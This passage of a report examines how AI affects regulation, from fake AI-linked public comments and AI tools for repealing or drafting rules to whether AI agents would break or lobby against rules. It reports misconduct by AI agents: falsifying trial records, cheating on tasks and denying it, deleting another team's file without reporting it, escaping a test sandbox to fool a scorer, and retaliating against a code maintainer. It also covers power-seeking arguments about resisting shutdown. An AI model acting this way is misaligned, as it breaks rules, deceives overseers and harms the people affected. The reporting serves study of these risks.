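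The argument about small firms applies well to laws like Colorado's original act, which covered many ordinary businesses that use AI, but poorly to state laws on catastrophic risk. California's main duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and New York amended its law to resemble California's, so a developer can prepare much the same documents for both. The FRONTIER Act would override these catastrophic-risk laws and leave most rules for deployers in place, whereas a federal law designed mainly to help small businesses would mostly override the rules for deployers.

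### Wins, losses and delays

The table counts a result as a win if the side that wanted to block, delay or waive a rule got its way.

| Attempt | Main decision-maker | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Congress | Loss |
| Override in the defense bill, 2025 | Congress | Loss |
| Stopping California's SB 1047, 2024 | Governor | Win |
| Stopping California's SB 53, 2025 | Governor | Loss |
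| Removing Tennessee's rules on advanced models, 2026 | Bill's sponsor and a committee | Win |
| Weakening Colorado's AI Act, 2026 | Legislature and governor | Partial win |
| Postponing the EU's high-risk duties, 2026 | Parliament and national governments | Delay |
| Prescription renewals in Utah, 2026 | State AI office | Win, with conditions |
| Driverless taxis in California, 2023 | State agencies | Win, though one company lost its permits |
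| Driverless taxis in New York State, 2026 | Legislature and governor | Loss |

That makes four wins, four losses, one partial win and one delay, with the FRONTIER Act undecided. These results mostly fit the prediction that exemptions are easier to get than repeals. All four wins depended on a governor, an agency or a committee, while both attempts to override state laws through Congress failed. Utah kept its licensing law and made a narrow exception to it, which also fits the expectation that doctors' licenses would be hard to weaken directly.

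Colorado and the EU fit less well, because full legislatures weakened or postponed major laws there. Tsebelis's point that veto players protect a law only when they disagree with one another may explain why. Colorado's governor had doubts about the state's AI Act from the day he signed it, and nearly everyone in Brussels accepted that the technical standards were late. Even so, neither legislature gave companies everything they wanted, much as Peltzman's model predicts for politicians who also need the public's support.

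Ten well-known cases can't establish a success rate, and the true rate may be higher because small waivers and quiet amendments get less coverage than fights in Congress. The wins also vary in size. The delay in Europe affects companies across 27 countries, while Tennessee's senators only removed rules that had never taken effect.

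## AI used to write comments, draft rules and review permits

AI makes it less work to write or read an objection to a project. Lobbyists, neighbors and officials can all use it, so whether it weakens review, licensing and permitting depends on who uses it most and for what.

### Letters to legislators

In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether state legislators would treat letters written by AI differently from letters written by people. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including gun control, taxes and policing. Kreps and Kriner then trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, to write similar letters. They sent 32,398 messages to 7,132 legislators, according to The Inter-Mountain's *Probably needs to be a law* (2023). The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians* reports that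 students wrote half of the messages and GPT-3 wrote the other half.

The legislators answered both kinds almost equally often. Reply rates differed by just 2 percent overall and did not differ on three of the six issues, according to Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*.

The replies suggest that offices mostly couldn't tell AI-written messages from human ones, or didn't try. They don't show that any legislator changed position, since many offices send everyone the same polite letter. Today's models write far better than GPT-3, though offices may also have become more suspicious.

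### The heater rules in Southern California

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people, voted 7 to 5 against rules meant to shift sales from gas heaters to electric ones. The agency had estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. Before the vote, the agency received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda get fewer than ten comments.

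The emails came through CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered" platform for advocacy campaigns, according to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, but he didn't say who paid for the campaign.

Despite that headline, nobody has established that AI wrote the emails. The article says it is unclear how the campaign used AI, and CiviClick's chief executive later denied using it in this case, according to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* The company says it contacted more than half a million people. If so, about 4 percent agreed to send a message, a rate a genuine campaign might achieve.

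There is better evidence that some people never agreed to send anything. Agency staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders and got five replies. Two people confirmed their messages and three knew nothing about them. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of unauthorized emails could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule the agency had written.

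Klink said the emails made "a massive difference in turning the tide", but Klink is a consultant with a reason to claim credit and was speaking in a sponsored article. Agency insiders also thought the emails had influenced the board. However, by Klink's count almost 40 local governments opposed the rules too, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any penalties on gas appliances. Two changed votes would have reversed the result, so either the emails or the threat of a lawsuit may have been decisive.

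Supporters of the rules also ran an online letter campaign, through Earthjustice's *Tell SoCal regulators*. Mass letters are an old and legitimate tactic. The serious charge against the CiviClick campaign is that it used people's names without their consent, which can be done without AI.

### Fake comments elsewhere

Similar disputes have followed. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people named as the senders of emails against air-quality rules said they had never sent them, Takemura reports. The firm that ran the campaign also advertises AI. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) describes a group that claimed victory when regulators recommended delaying rules that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. As in Southern California, the use of AI is only alleged, and the regulators may have had other reasons for recommending the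 delay.

Fake comments can target projects as well as rules. Officials in some American communities have received large numbers of seemingly fake messages opposing renewable energy projects, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026).

A much larger flood of bot responses failed in Britain. In October 2023 the government consulted the public on restricting disposable vapes and got 118,756 responses. Black (2026), in *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?*, cites a University of Edinburgh study that found the health department had identified 76 percent of them as fraudulent. Of the valid responses, 79.6 percent supported the plans. If the fraudulent responses had been counted and all of them had opposed the plans, support would have appeared to be about 19 percent. However, these bots mostly answered multiple-choice questions, so they were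 easier to write than bots that send thousands of different letters.

People who use AI honestly can also burden an agency. Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information, who hears appeals when public bodies refuse to release environmental records, stopped accepting appeals by email in April 2026. Staff had complained of long AI-written submissions with mistakes and irrelevant references. One official wrote that some appeals were so long "you are at risk of missing something", according to TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026). People must now appeal by post or through a web form with a word limit.

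Each Irish appeal also costs €50. At that price, 20,000 comments would cost €1 million, which would deter most fake campaigns. But a fee would also deter a neighbor with little money, while a large company could easily pay it. Checking identities when people submit comments seems fairer, and the Southern California agency is considering a secure portal. Checking afterwards worked badly there because 167 of the 172 people never replied.

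### Can chatbots change people's minds about a rule?

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*Science*, December 2025), reports the largest experiment on political persuasion by AI. It covered 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

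The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinions by about 12 points, compared with 6 or 7 for a 200-word written message. A month after one of the experiments, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 16 points overall and 26 points among people who had disagreed at first. But 30 percent of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

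*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a second study, published in *Nature*, with more than 2,000 participants. In that study, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her after about six minutes. Opinions about a presidential candidate may be harder to change than opinions about an unfamiliar policy.

Newer models may persuade better, although Hackenburg and colleagues predicted that ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points. Special training mattered more, making a small model that anyone can download about as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o. A neighborhood group, not just a gas company, could therefore afford a persuasive chatbot.

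Shifting survey answers would not by itself change a rule. Someone who moves from 30 to 42 on the scale still disagrees. Participants were paid, while a developer would have to find people willing to argue with its chatbot for free. Suppose 2 percent of a county's residents did so and each moved by 12 points. The county's average opinion would move by 0.24 points, and about 0.1 points of that shift would remain a month later. Those residents would then have to vote or comment differently, and officials would have to respond. Opponents could also run their own chatbot.

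Persuading the 13 voting members of Southern California's air quality board would matter much more, but neither experiment tested officials. Officials hear from both sides and often have staff who can check a claim.

### Choosing rules to delete

In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led until May of that year, built an AI tool to select federal rules for repeal. It was supposed to analyze about 200,000 rules and get rid of half of them by January 2026. TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* reports that the tool made decisions on 1,083 sections of housing regulation in under two weeks. Checking those decisions would take one lawyer 27 weeks of full-time work if each took an hour.

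An employee of the Department of Housing and Urban Development said the tool had made several errors, including about whether rules went beyond the underlying statute, according to The Daily Beast's *DOGE Goons Use AI to Delete Hundreds of Federal Regulations*. Nobody has published an error rate. The department said it did not intend the tool to replace its staff's judgment.

The instructions to staff may have mattered more than the software. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes documents on SweetREX, a tool that DOGE pitched to the housing department that summer. The documents told staff to treat elimination as "the default case" and to write down their reasons if they disagreed. An employee with no time to check a recommendation would therefore let it stand. Congress similarly shifted the burden of proof for aircraft certification in 2018.

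DOGE claimed that SweetREX would cut the time needed to make a rule by at least 90 percent, in part by reducing the review of more than 100,000 public comments from 36 hours to 2.4. But 36 hours would allow only about 1.3 seconds per comment, which is too little time for a person to read one. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that the work often took weeks. SweetREX could therefore save even more time than DOGE claimed, but only because almost nobody would read the comments.

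San Francisco used similar technology more carefully. The city and a Stanford laboratory built a tool to search nearly 16 million words of city law for reports that officials must write. The tool found 528, and the city targeted 140 for elimination, according to the Cato Institute's *Breaking Bureaucracy with Artificial Intelligence*. Eliminating reports that nobody reads removes no protection, and the city evidently chose to keep most of the 528.

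Notice & Comment observed in early 2026 that the expected mass repeal of federal rules had "yet to materialize". AI can pick a rule to repeal in seconds, but the agency must usually still publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons that will hold up in court. FedScoop's sources could not tell whether the housing department had repealed anything because of SweetREX.

Guidance documents are easier to withdraw than rules because withdrawing them usually doesn't require public comment. The Department of Veterans Affairs used AI to repeal some guidance that conflicted with the administration's priorities, according to Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions*, which is based on records the legal group obtained. This fits the prediction that changes with few veto points happen first.

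### Drafting rules in 20 minutes

The Department of Transportation plans to use Google's Gemini to write rules on subjects such as aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues, "We want good enough." He wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days, since Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes for its part.

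At a demonstration in December 2025, the presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work. One employee recalled that Gemini then produced something that looked like a proposed rule but seemed to lack the regulatory text. Staff would be responsible for catching mistakes, but the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, since Trump returned to office. The department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule.

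Faster drafting shortens only part of the process. If a rule takes two years and drafting takes six months, instant drafting would cut the total by a quarter, minus the time spent checking the draft. Skerry (2026) argues in *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, that checking an AI's evidence properly would probably take longer than having experts assemble it. Skerry gives no measurements. The claim may be true of a complicated safety rule, but it seems unlikely for a routine one.

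Sloppy drafting could also make repeals easier to overturn. Even the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright*, which supports using AI to search for unnecessary rules, warns that a court could strike down a final rule full of errors. Challengers can attack a false statement in a rule without showing that AI wrote it. Challenging the use of AI itself will be harder. The law professor Bridget Dooling points out that agencies don't acknowledge using AI in specific rules, so outsiders don't know which ones to challenge on that ground (Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) reprints the abstract).

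The same tools would also help a later government write stricter rules faster, which could shorten the time it takes to repair a weakened rule. They would help less at an agency that no longer has experts who know what the rule should require.

### Reading every comment

Agencies have paid contractors to sort public comments for years. In GovExec's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026), Cary Coglianese, a professor of regulation, recalls contractors who photocopied comments, cut them out and sorted the pieces into categories. Software now sorts comments much faster. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether each commenter supports or opposes a rule, and the Department of Transportation uses it to categorize comments and detect their sentiment, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee,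 2026).

Suppose an agency gets 20,000 comments, 20 of which point out a real error in its proposal. Reading them all at five minutes each would take one person about ten months. If staff have time to read only a random 1,000, they can expect to find one of the 20. An AI tool that misses a fifth of those 20 would find 16. Used this way, AI would make a large number of comments much less harmful and would leave the agency better informed.

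The tool has to look for errors, though, because counting comments for and against a rule would discard the useful part of those 20 and reward whoever sent the most. Officials could also tell a tool to ignore comments they dislike. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights fears this because DOGE staff asked ChatGPT to judge, in under 120 characters, whether each humanities grant involved diversity programs.

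Even a perfect reading of the comments can't show whether 20,000 people really hold an opinion. This matters less to a federal agency, which is supposed to weigh arguments, than to a county commission or an air board with elected members, who want to know how many voters are angry. Fake comments are therefore likely to work best on local bodies, which also have the least money to detect them.

### Checking permit applications

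AI could save the most time with the least loss of scrutiny by catching incomplete applications. A missing form can send an application to the back of the line, and catching the omission early requires no judgment about whether the project is safe. The Cato Institute reports that Honolulu cut the time to complete residential permits by 70 percent with this kind of system. The Department of Energy is testing a similar system for grid connections.

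The Honolulu figure is encouraging but incomplete. The Cato Institute, which favors lighter regulation, gives no error rate and doesn't say how much of the improvement came from other changes. A house is also much simpler to review than a gas-fired power plant. Information about federal agencies is even scarcer. Lawyers said in late 2025 that it was hard to learn how, when and why agencies were using AI in environmental permitting, according to *Feds' Use Of AI In Permitting, Rulemaking Raises Concerns* (Rodriguez, 2025).

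AI can't shorten some parts of permitting, such as a year of air monitoring at a site or the 30 days neighbors need to comment. But suppose an air permit takes 14 months, including four months when the applicant and the agency exchange corrections and another four when the application waits for an overworked engineer. If AI eliminated the first four months and halved the second, the permit would take eight months with the same monitoring, emission limits and public comment period. Saving those six months would be worth about $1.4 billion to the $10 billion project that loses 30 percent of its value a year while it waits, and developers would have less to gain from abolishing the review.

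AI's effect on review depends on what agencies do with the time it saves. Engineers could give difficult applications more attention if their office keeps all of them. But an office that uses AI to justify halving its staff would have too few people to catch the software's errors, much as the FAA had too few engineers to supervise Boeing's.

### Who gains more from cheaper pressure

Residents can use AI to challenge a project that they couldn't have afforded to fight before. A homeowner who stands to lose $20,000 might not pay a consultant $15,000 to check a developer's emissions estimate, but could ask a chatbot to look for mistakes and then take the best ones to a hearing. Companies have always been able to hire experts, so this kind of help should narrow the gap between the two sides. (The Irish appeals are a reminder that the homeowner had better check the chatbot's references.)

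AI is much less useful to people with little at stake. In the earlier example of the clean air rule, a letter to a senator was worth a fiftieth of a cent to its writer, so it wouldn't be worthwhile even if AI cut the time it takes from an hour to a minute. Advocacy groups already make sending a letter nearly that easy. For example, opponents of data centers can sign Food & Water Watch's *Don't Roll Back Public Comments*, a ready-made letter against the EPA's proposal on minor air permits, by filling in their names and addresses.

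Fake comments, by contrast, are most useful to a side with money and few real supporters. Data center developers are often in that position, since about 70 percent of Americans oppose having a data center nearby. None of the fake-comment cases described here involved a data center, and a developer caught inventing local support would probably lose some of its real support. But commissioners at a contested zoning hearing may not learn that comments were fake until after they have voted.

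## Whether AI agents would press against rules themselves

When people use AI to write comments or select rules for repeal, they have already decided to put pressure on a rule. An AI agent might also do so without anyone telling it to. The argument for expecting this has four steps:

1. Companies reward agents for results such as sales, growth or finished buildings.
2. A permit that delays those results is an obstacle.
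3. Removing obstacles helps with almost any goal.
4. Capable agents will therefore tend to remove them, including by weakening the rules.

The third step comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would tend to use some of the same means, such as gathering resources and resisting shutdown. Freedom from permit requirements would be another such means, because an agent can do more if nobody has the power to stop it, whether its goal is to cure a disease or to sell advertising.

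The first two steps are weaker than they look. An agent whose task ends on Friday gains nothing from a law that changes in two years. An agent can also meet a permit requirement by applying for the permit, which is usually much cheaper than changing the law. The argument therefore applies best to agents that run a business or a building program for years and face the same rule repeatedly.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

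Alexander Turner and co-authors expressed the third step mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019; published at a conference in 2021). They asked what an agent that plans perfectly would do under many different goals. An agent's power in a given position is roughly the best result it could get from there, averaged over those goals.

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to one outcome and the right door to a choice of three, and the agent's goal assigns each outcome a random value. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so the right door is the better choice for three goals in four. In general, a door with n outcomes beats a door with m other outcomes with probability

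n/(n + m).

The theorem's implication for permits depends on how well officials enforce them. An office that can refuse a permit closes off some outcomes, so under most goals an agent would seem to do better by escaping the office's control. But if officials reliably shut down agents that break rules, breaking a rule leaves an agent with only one outcome, shutdown, and under most goals it does better by obeying.

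The theorem has other limits. A move toward a position with more power isn't always more likely to be the best one, because gathering options can be a detour. Turner and co-authors give an example in which values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A position with three outcomes then has a power of 3/4 and one with two has a power of 2/3, but the move toward the first is less likely to be the best one. Real agents also don't plan perfectly, and developers don't choose agents' goals at random. A result about most possible goals can't rule out training an agent to have one of the others, such as a goal that includes obeying the law.

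### Agents with a target to meet

Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tested how well agents follow rules that conflict with a performance target. They built 40 simulated work tasks. In one, an agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 meet the medical criteria. Its instructions forbid recruiting anyone else, so it cannot meet the target honestly. One model falsified the records of 25 ineligible patients and described this as correcting errors.

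Each task had two versions. In one, the agent was ordered to meet the target, and in the other it was told only that a lot depended on the result. A panel of AI models then scored how serious any violation was.

Among 12 models, the share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from zero for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 percent for xAI's Grok 4.20. Nine models had rates of 25 percent or more. Orders made only a modest difference. Where both versions of a task produced a valid run, agents broke rules in 34 percent of runs with an order and 29 percent without one.

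Ignorance of the rules explains few of these violations. When Li and colleagues later asked the models to judge their own conduct, the models recognized 83 percent of their violations as unethical. How often agents broke the rules also depended heavily on the setting. Agents that prepared data for a journal article manipulated it in 67 percent of runs, compared with under 5 percent for agents with a very similar task for a grant application.

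Claude Opus 4.7's result supports the reply that developers can train agents to value compliance. It had no violations in 80 runs, although with only 40 different tasks its true rate could be as high as about 9 percent. But newer models aren't always better. Violation rates fell between earlier and newer models in five families and rose in four. The only changes clearly larger than chance were increases, from 40 to 63 percent for Grok and from 6 to 21 percent for OpenAI's GPT.

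If training teaches an agent to treat a violation as a $1 million cost, it will obey a rule when breaking it would gain $100,000, but not when breaking it would avoid a $5.5 billion delay. Li and colleagues recommend training agents to treat rules as limits on which plans they may consider, rather than to weigh violations against success.

These tasks were meant to tempt the agents, and Li and colleagues warn that the results don't estimate how often agents break rules in real use. No human checked the AI judges' scores.

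### Cheating rates in December 2026

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers newer models, in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a file another team was still using and didn't report it.

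| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

(The highest rate matches Grok 4.20's in the other benchmark only by coincidence.)

Some of the strongest models tested cheated least, which suggests that greater capability alone does not make agents break rules. Cheating rates for two Google models differed almost eightfold, so how a developer trains each model probably matters a lot. The estimates are rough, though. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers. Some models may also behave better when they recognize a test.

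Telling AI agents not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found that the strictest instructions cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on such tasks cheated, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. A permit office therefore shouldn't rely on an applicant's AI agent to report its own violations.

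Agents have also broken rules outside simulations. Faisal describes how OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

### Training to win can teach dishonesty

Developers can also accidentally teach a model to break a rule. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to appeal to customers, voters and social media users. Each model wrote pairs of messages about the same product, candidate or news story. Twenty simulated people, played by another AI model, chose the message they preferred from each pair, and El and Zou trained each model on its winning messages. In the version discussed below, the models also learned to predict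 the audience's reasons for its choices.

| Task and model | Wins against its untrained version | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Although the models had instructions to stay truthful, harmful content, including disinformation, populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behavior, rose in 18 of El and Zou's 20 comparisons. The best-known figure, a 189 percent rise in disinformation, is an increase from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of Qwen's social media posts. Most of the other increases were much smaller, and Llama's disinformation on social media fell. The audiences were simulated, but real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 56 percent of 925 comparisons.

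A company could similarly train an agent on which permit applications officials approve. The agent would probably learn to write clearer and more complete applications, but it might also learn to exaggerate in places that officials rarely check, and the company might never know. El and Zou didn't test this.

### Teams in which nobody takes responsibility

A company may divide a large project among several agents. *Aligning AI Teams* compared single agents with teams that used the same model (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026). One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

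The agents had to choose between safety and cost. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95 percent of the cases meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient.

Teams of AI agents, with one manager and eight programmers, usually chose less safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing the team on a different task.

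Srinivasan and colleagues found that agents in teams were less likely to test the whole system, notice the harm or try to fix it. These behaviors statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less of the gap on the news task. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

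The study covered only Claude models, and its targets could not all be met at once. Still, the failure resembles the 737 MAX case, in which some FAA staff knew about the redesign but the certification engineers didn't. One agent could estimate a power plant's emissions and another could schedule its construction, without either checking that the permit had arrived. Permit agencies could ask each applicant to name a person responsible for the whole project.

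Agents can also learn misconduct from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents knew that any work that passed the visible tests would count, 33 percent cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34 percent of agents cheated. If permit applicants' agents shared their work, rejecting one bad application might not stop others from copying it, so officials would also have to close the loophole.

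### Campaigning to change a rule is different

The agents in these studies broke or neglected rules while doing a task, and none of the studies tested whether an agent would campaign to change a rule. Campaigning usually takes longer than breaking a rule, happens at least partly in public and depends on persuading people who can refuse. Cheating rates are therefore poor evidence of how often agents would campaign.

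Training agents to obey the law might not stop them from campaigning against rules, because lobbying is legal. An agent that won't break a rule may have more reason to change it than one that ignores it. Developers would also have to train agents not to seek political influence unless a person has asked them to.

AI agents could campaign against rules very cheaply. A campaign that used $10,000 of computing would cover its cost if it raised the chance of avoiding a $5.5 billion delay by only about two in a million. An agent that weighed only the cost of computing against the cost of delay would campaign against a great many rules. A sensible developer would also count the damage to its reputation, which could easily exceed $10,000.

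Brief web searches in December 2026 found no case of an AI agent campaigning on its own initiative to change a law or a permit requirement. A longer search might find one.

The closest case involved a private rule. AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reprints an account by Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free charting tool. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to the code. Shambaugh rejected it because the project requires a human who understands the change to be involved. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity and asking whether "gatekeepers like Scott Shambaugh" should decide who may contribute.

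This was an attack on an approval rule and the person who enforced it, which is close to what the instrumental argument predicts. It didn't get the code accepted, and the agent later apologized. Shambaugh thought nobody had told the agent to write the post. According to a follow-up, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the person who ran the agent later came forward anonymously and described it as a social experiment, so it is hard to know how much that person's instructions contributed.

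Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified user reports of misbehaving AI agents. None of its categories covers campaigns against rules. This is only weak evidence that such campaigns are rare, because users mostly report trouble with their own projects, and the 1,555 reports labeled "other misalignment" could include some.

### Who answers for an agent that lobbies

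Someone sets up each agent, but the public may not be able to find out who. Shambaugh points out that people can run agents like MJ Rathbun on their own computers with free software, so no company can shut them all down.

Even when a company openly runs an AI agent, disclosure law may not cover the agent's lobbying. The federal Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 defines a lobbyist as an individual who is paid to lobby, makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least 20 percent of their time for a client on lobbying. An AI agent probably isn't an individual under the Act. An employee who spends two hours of a 40-hour week supervising an agent that contacts hundreds of congressional offices would be well below the 20 percent threshold. A rule based on the number of contacts would fit agents better than one based on hours.

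AI companies' policies on lobbying have differed. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 prohibited lobbying with its models. In August 2025, Anthropic had announced that it would narrow a similar ban to cover only deceptive or disruptive political uses and the targeting of voters. Such policies are hard to enforce against someone who runs a freely available model on their own computer.

For now, people do the lobbying about AI agents. Semafor's *AI agents are getting a lobby group in DC* reports that a lobbying firm, Aquia Group, organized a new group, the Agentic Futures Initiative, to educate lawmakers about the technology. If an agent starts a campaign, the company that deployed it will often benefit, and outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the company asked for the campaign or failed to stop it.

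### Losing influence without a hostile agent

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and co-authors, 2025) argues that people could lose control of rules even if every AI agent obeyed its instructions. In the paper's account, governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, customers and voters. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to people. This could happen without any single breakthrough, because each replacement can make sense by itself.

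The intelligence curse is a similar argument about government revenue, but gradual disempowerment also covers the people who carry out decisions. Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market by refusing to approve it, and a whistleblower gave Congress Boeing's survey of its representatives. If an improper order needs the cooperation of n employees, and each independently has a probability q of objecting, the chance that nobody objects is

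(1 − q)^n.

If each employee independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing a bad order, the chance that no one refuses is 13 percent in an office of 40 people and 81 percent in an office of four. An agency that replaced 36 of its 40 permit reviewers with AI might process applications faster and make fewer mistakes, but it would also lose most of the people who could refuse a bad order. The AI might refuse too, but the agency's leaders could choose a system that doesn't.

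The effects could reinforce one another. If AI made companies richer and workers less necessary, companies could spend more on politics while workers' strikes lost force. If this led to looser rules, companies could then replace more workers faster. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes this kind of risk as unintentional and caused by many AI systems rather than one. Safety tests of a single model would therefore probably miss it.

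*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps advancing uninterrupted while people lose influence. The November 2026 votes against data centers suggest that people might well interrupt that advance. Kulveit and co-authors don't claim that the outcome is inevitable, but they think preventing it would take international coordination and comprehensive regulation. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will take decades to transform society, people would have much longer to respond.

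People also don't have to be economically useful to have political power. Politicians in rich democracies are reluctant to cut pensions, even though most pensioners don't work. This is a strong reply as long as elections decide who governs. But elections depend on officials who count votes honestly, judges who enforce the results, and police and soldiers who obey those judges. Replacing these people with AI would be much more dangerous than replacing the clerks who check whether a permit application is complete.
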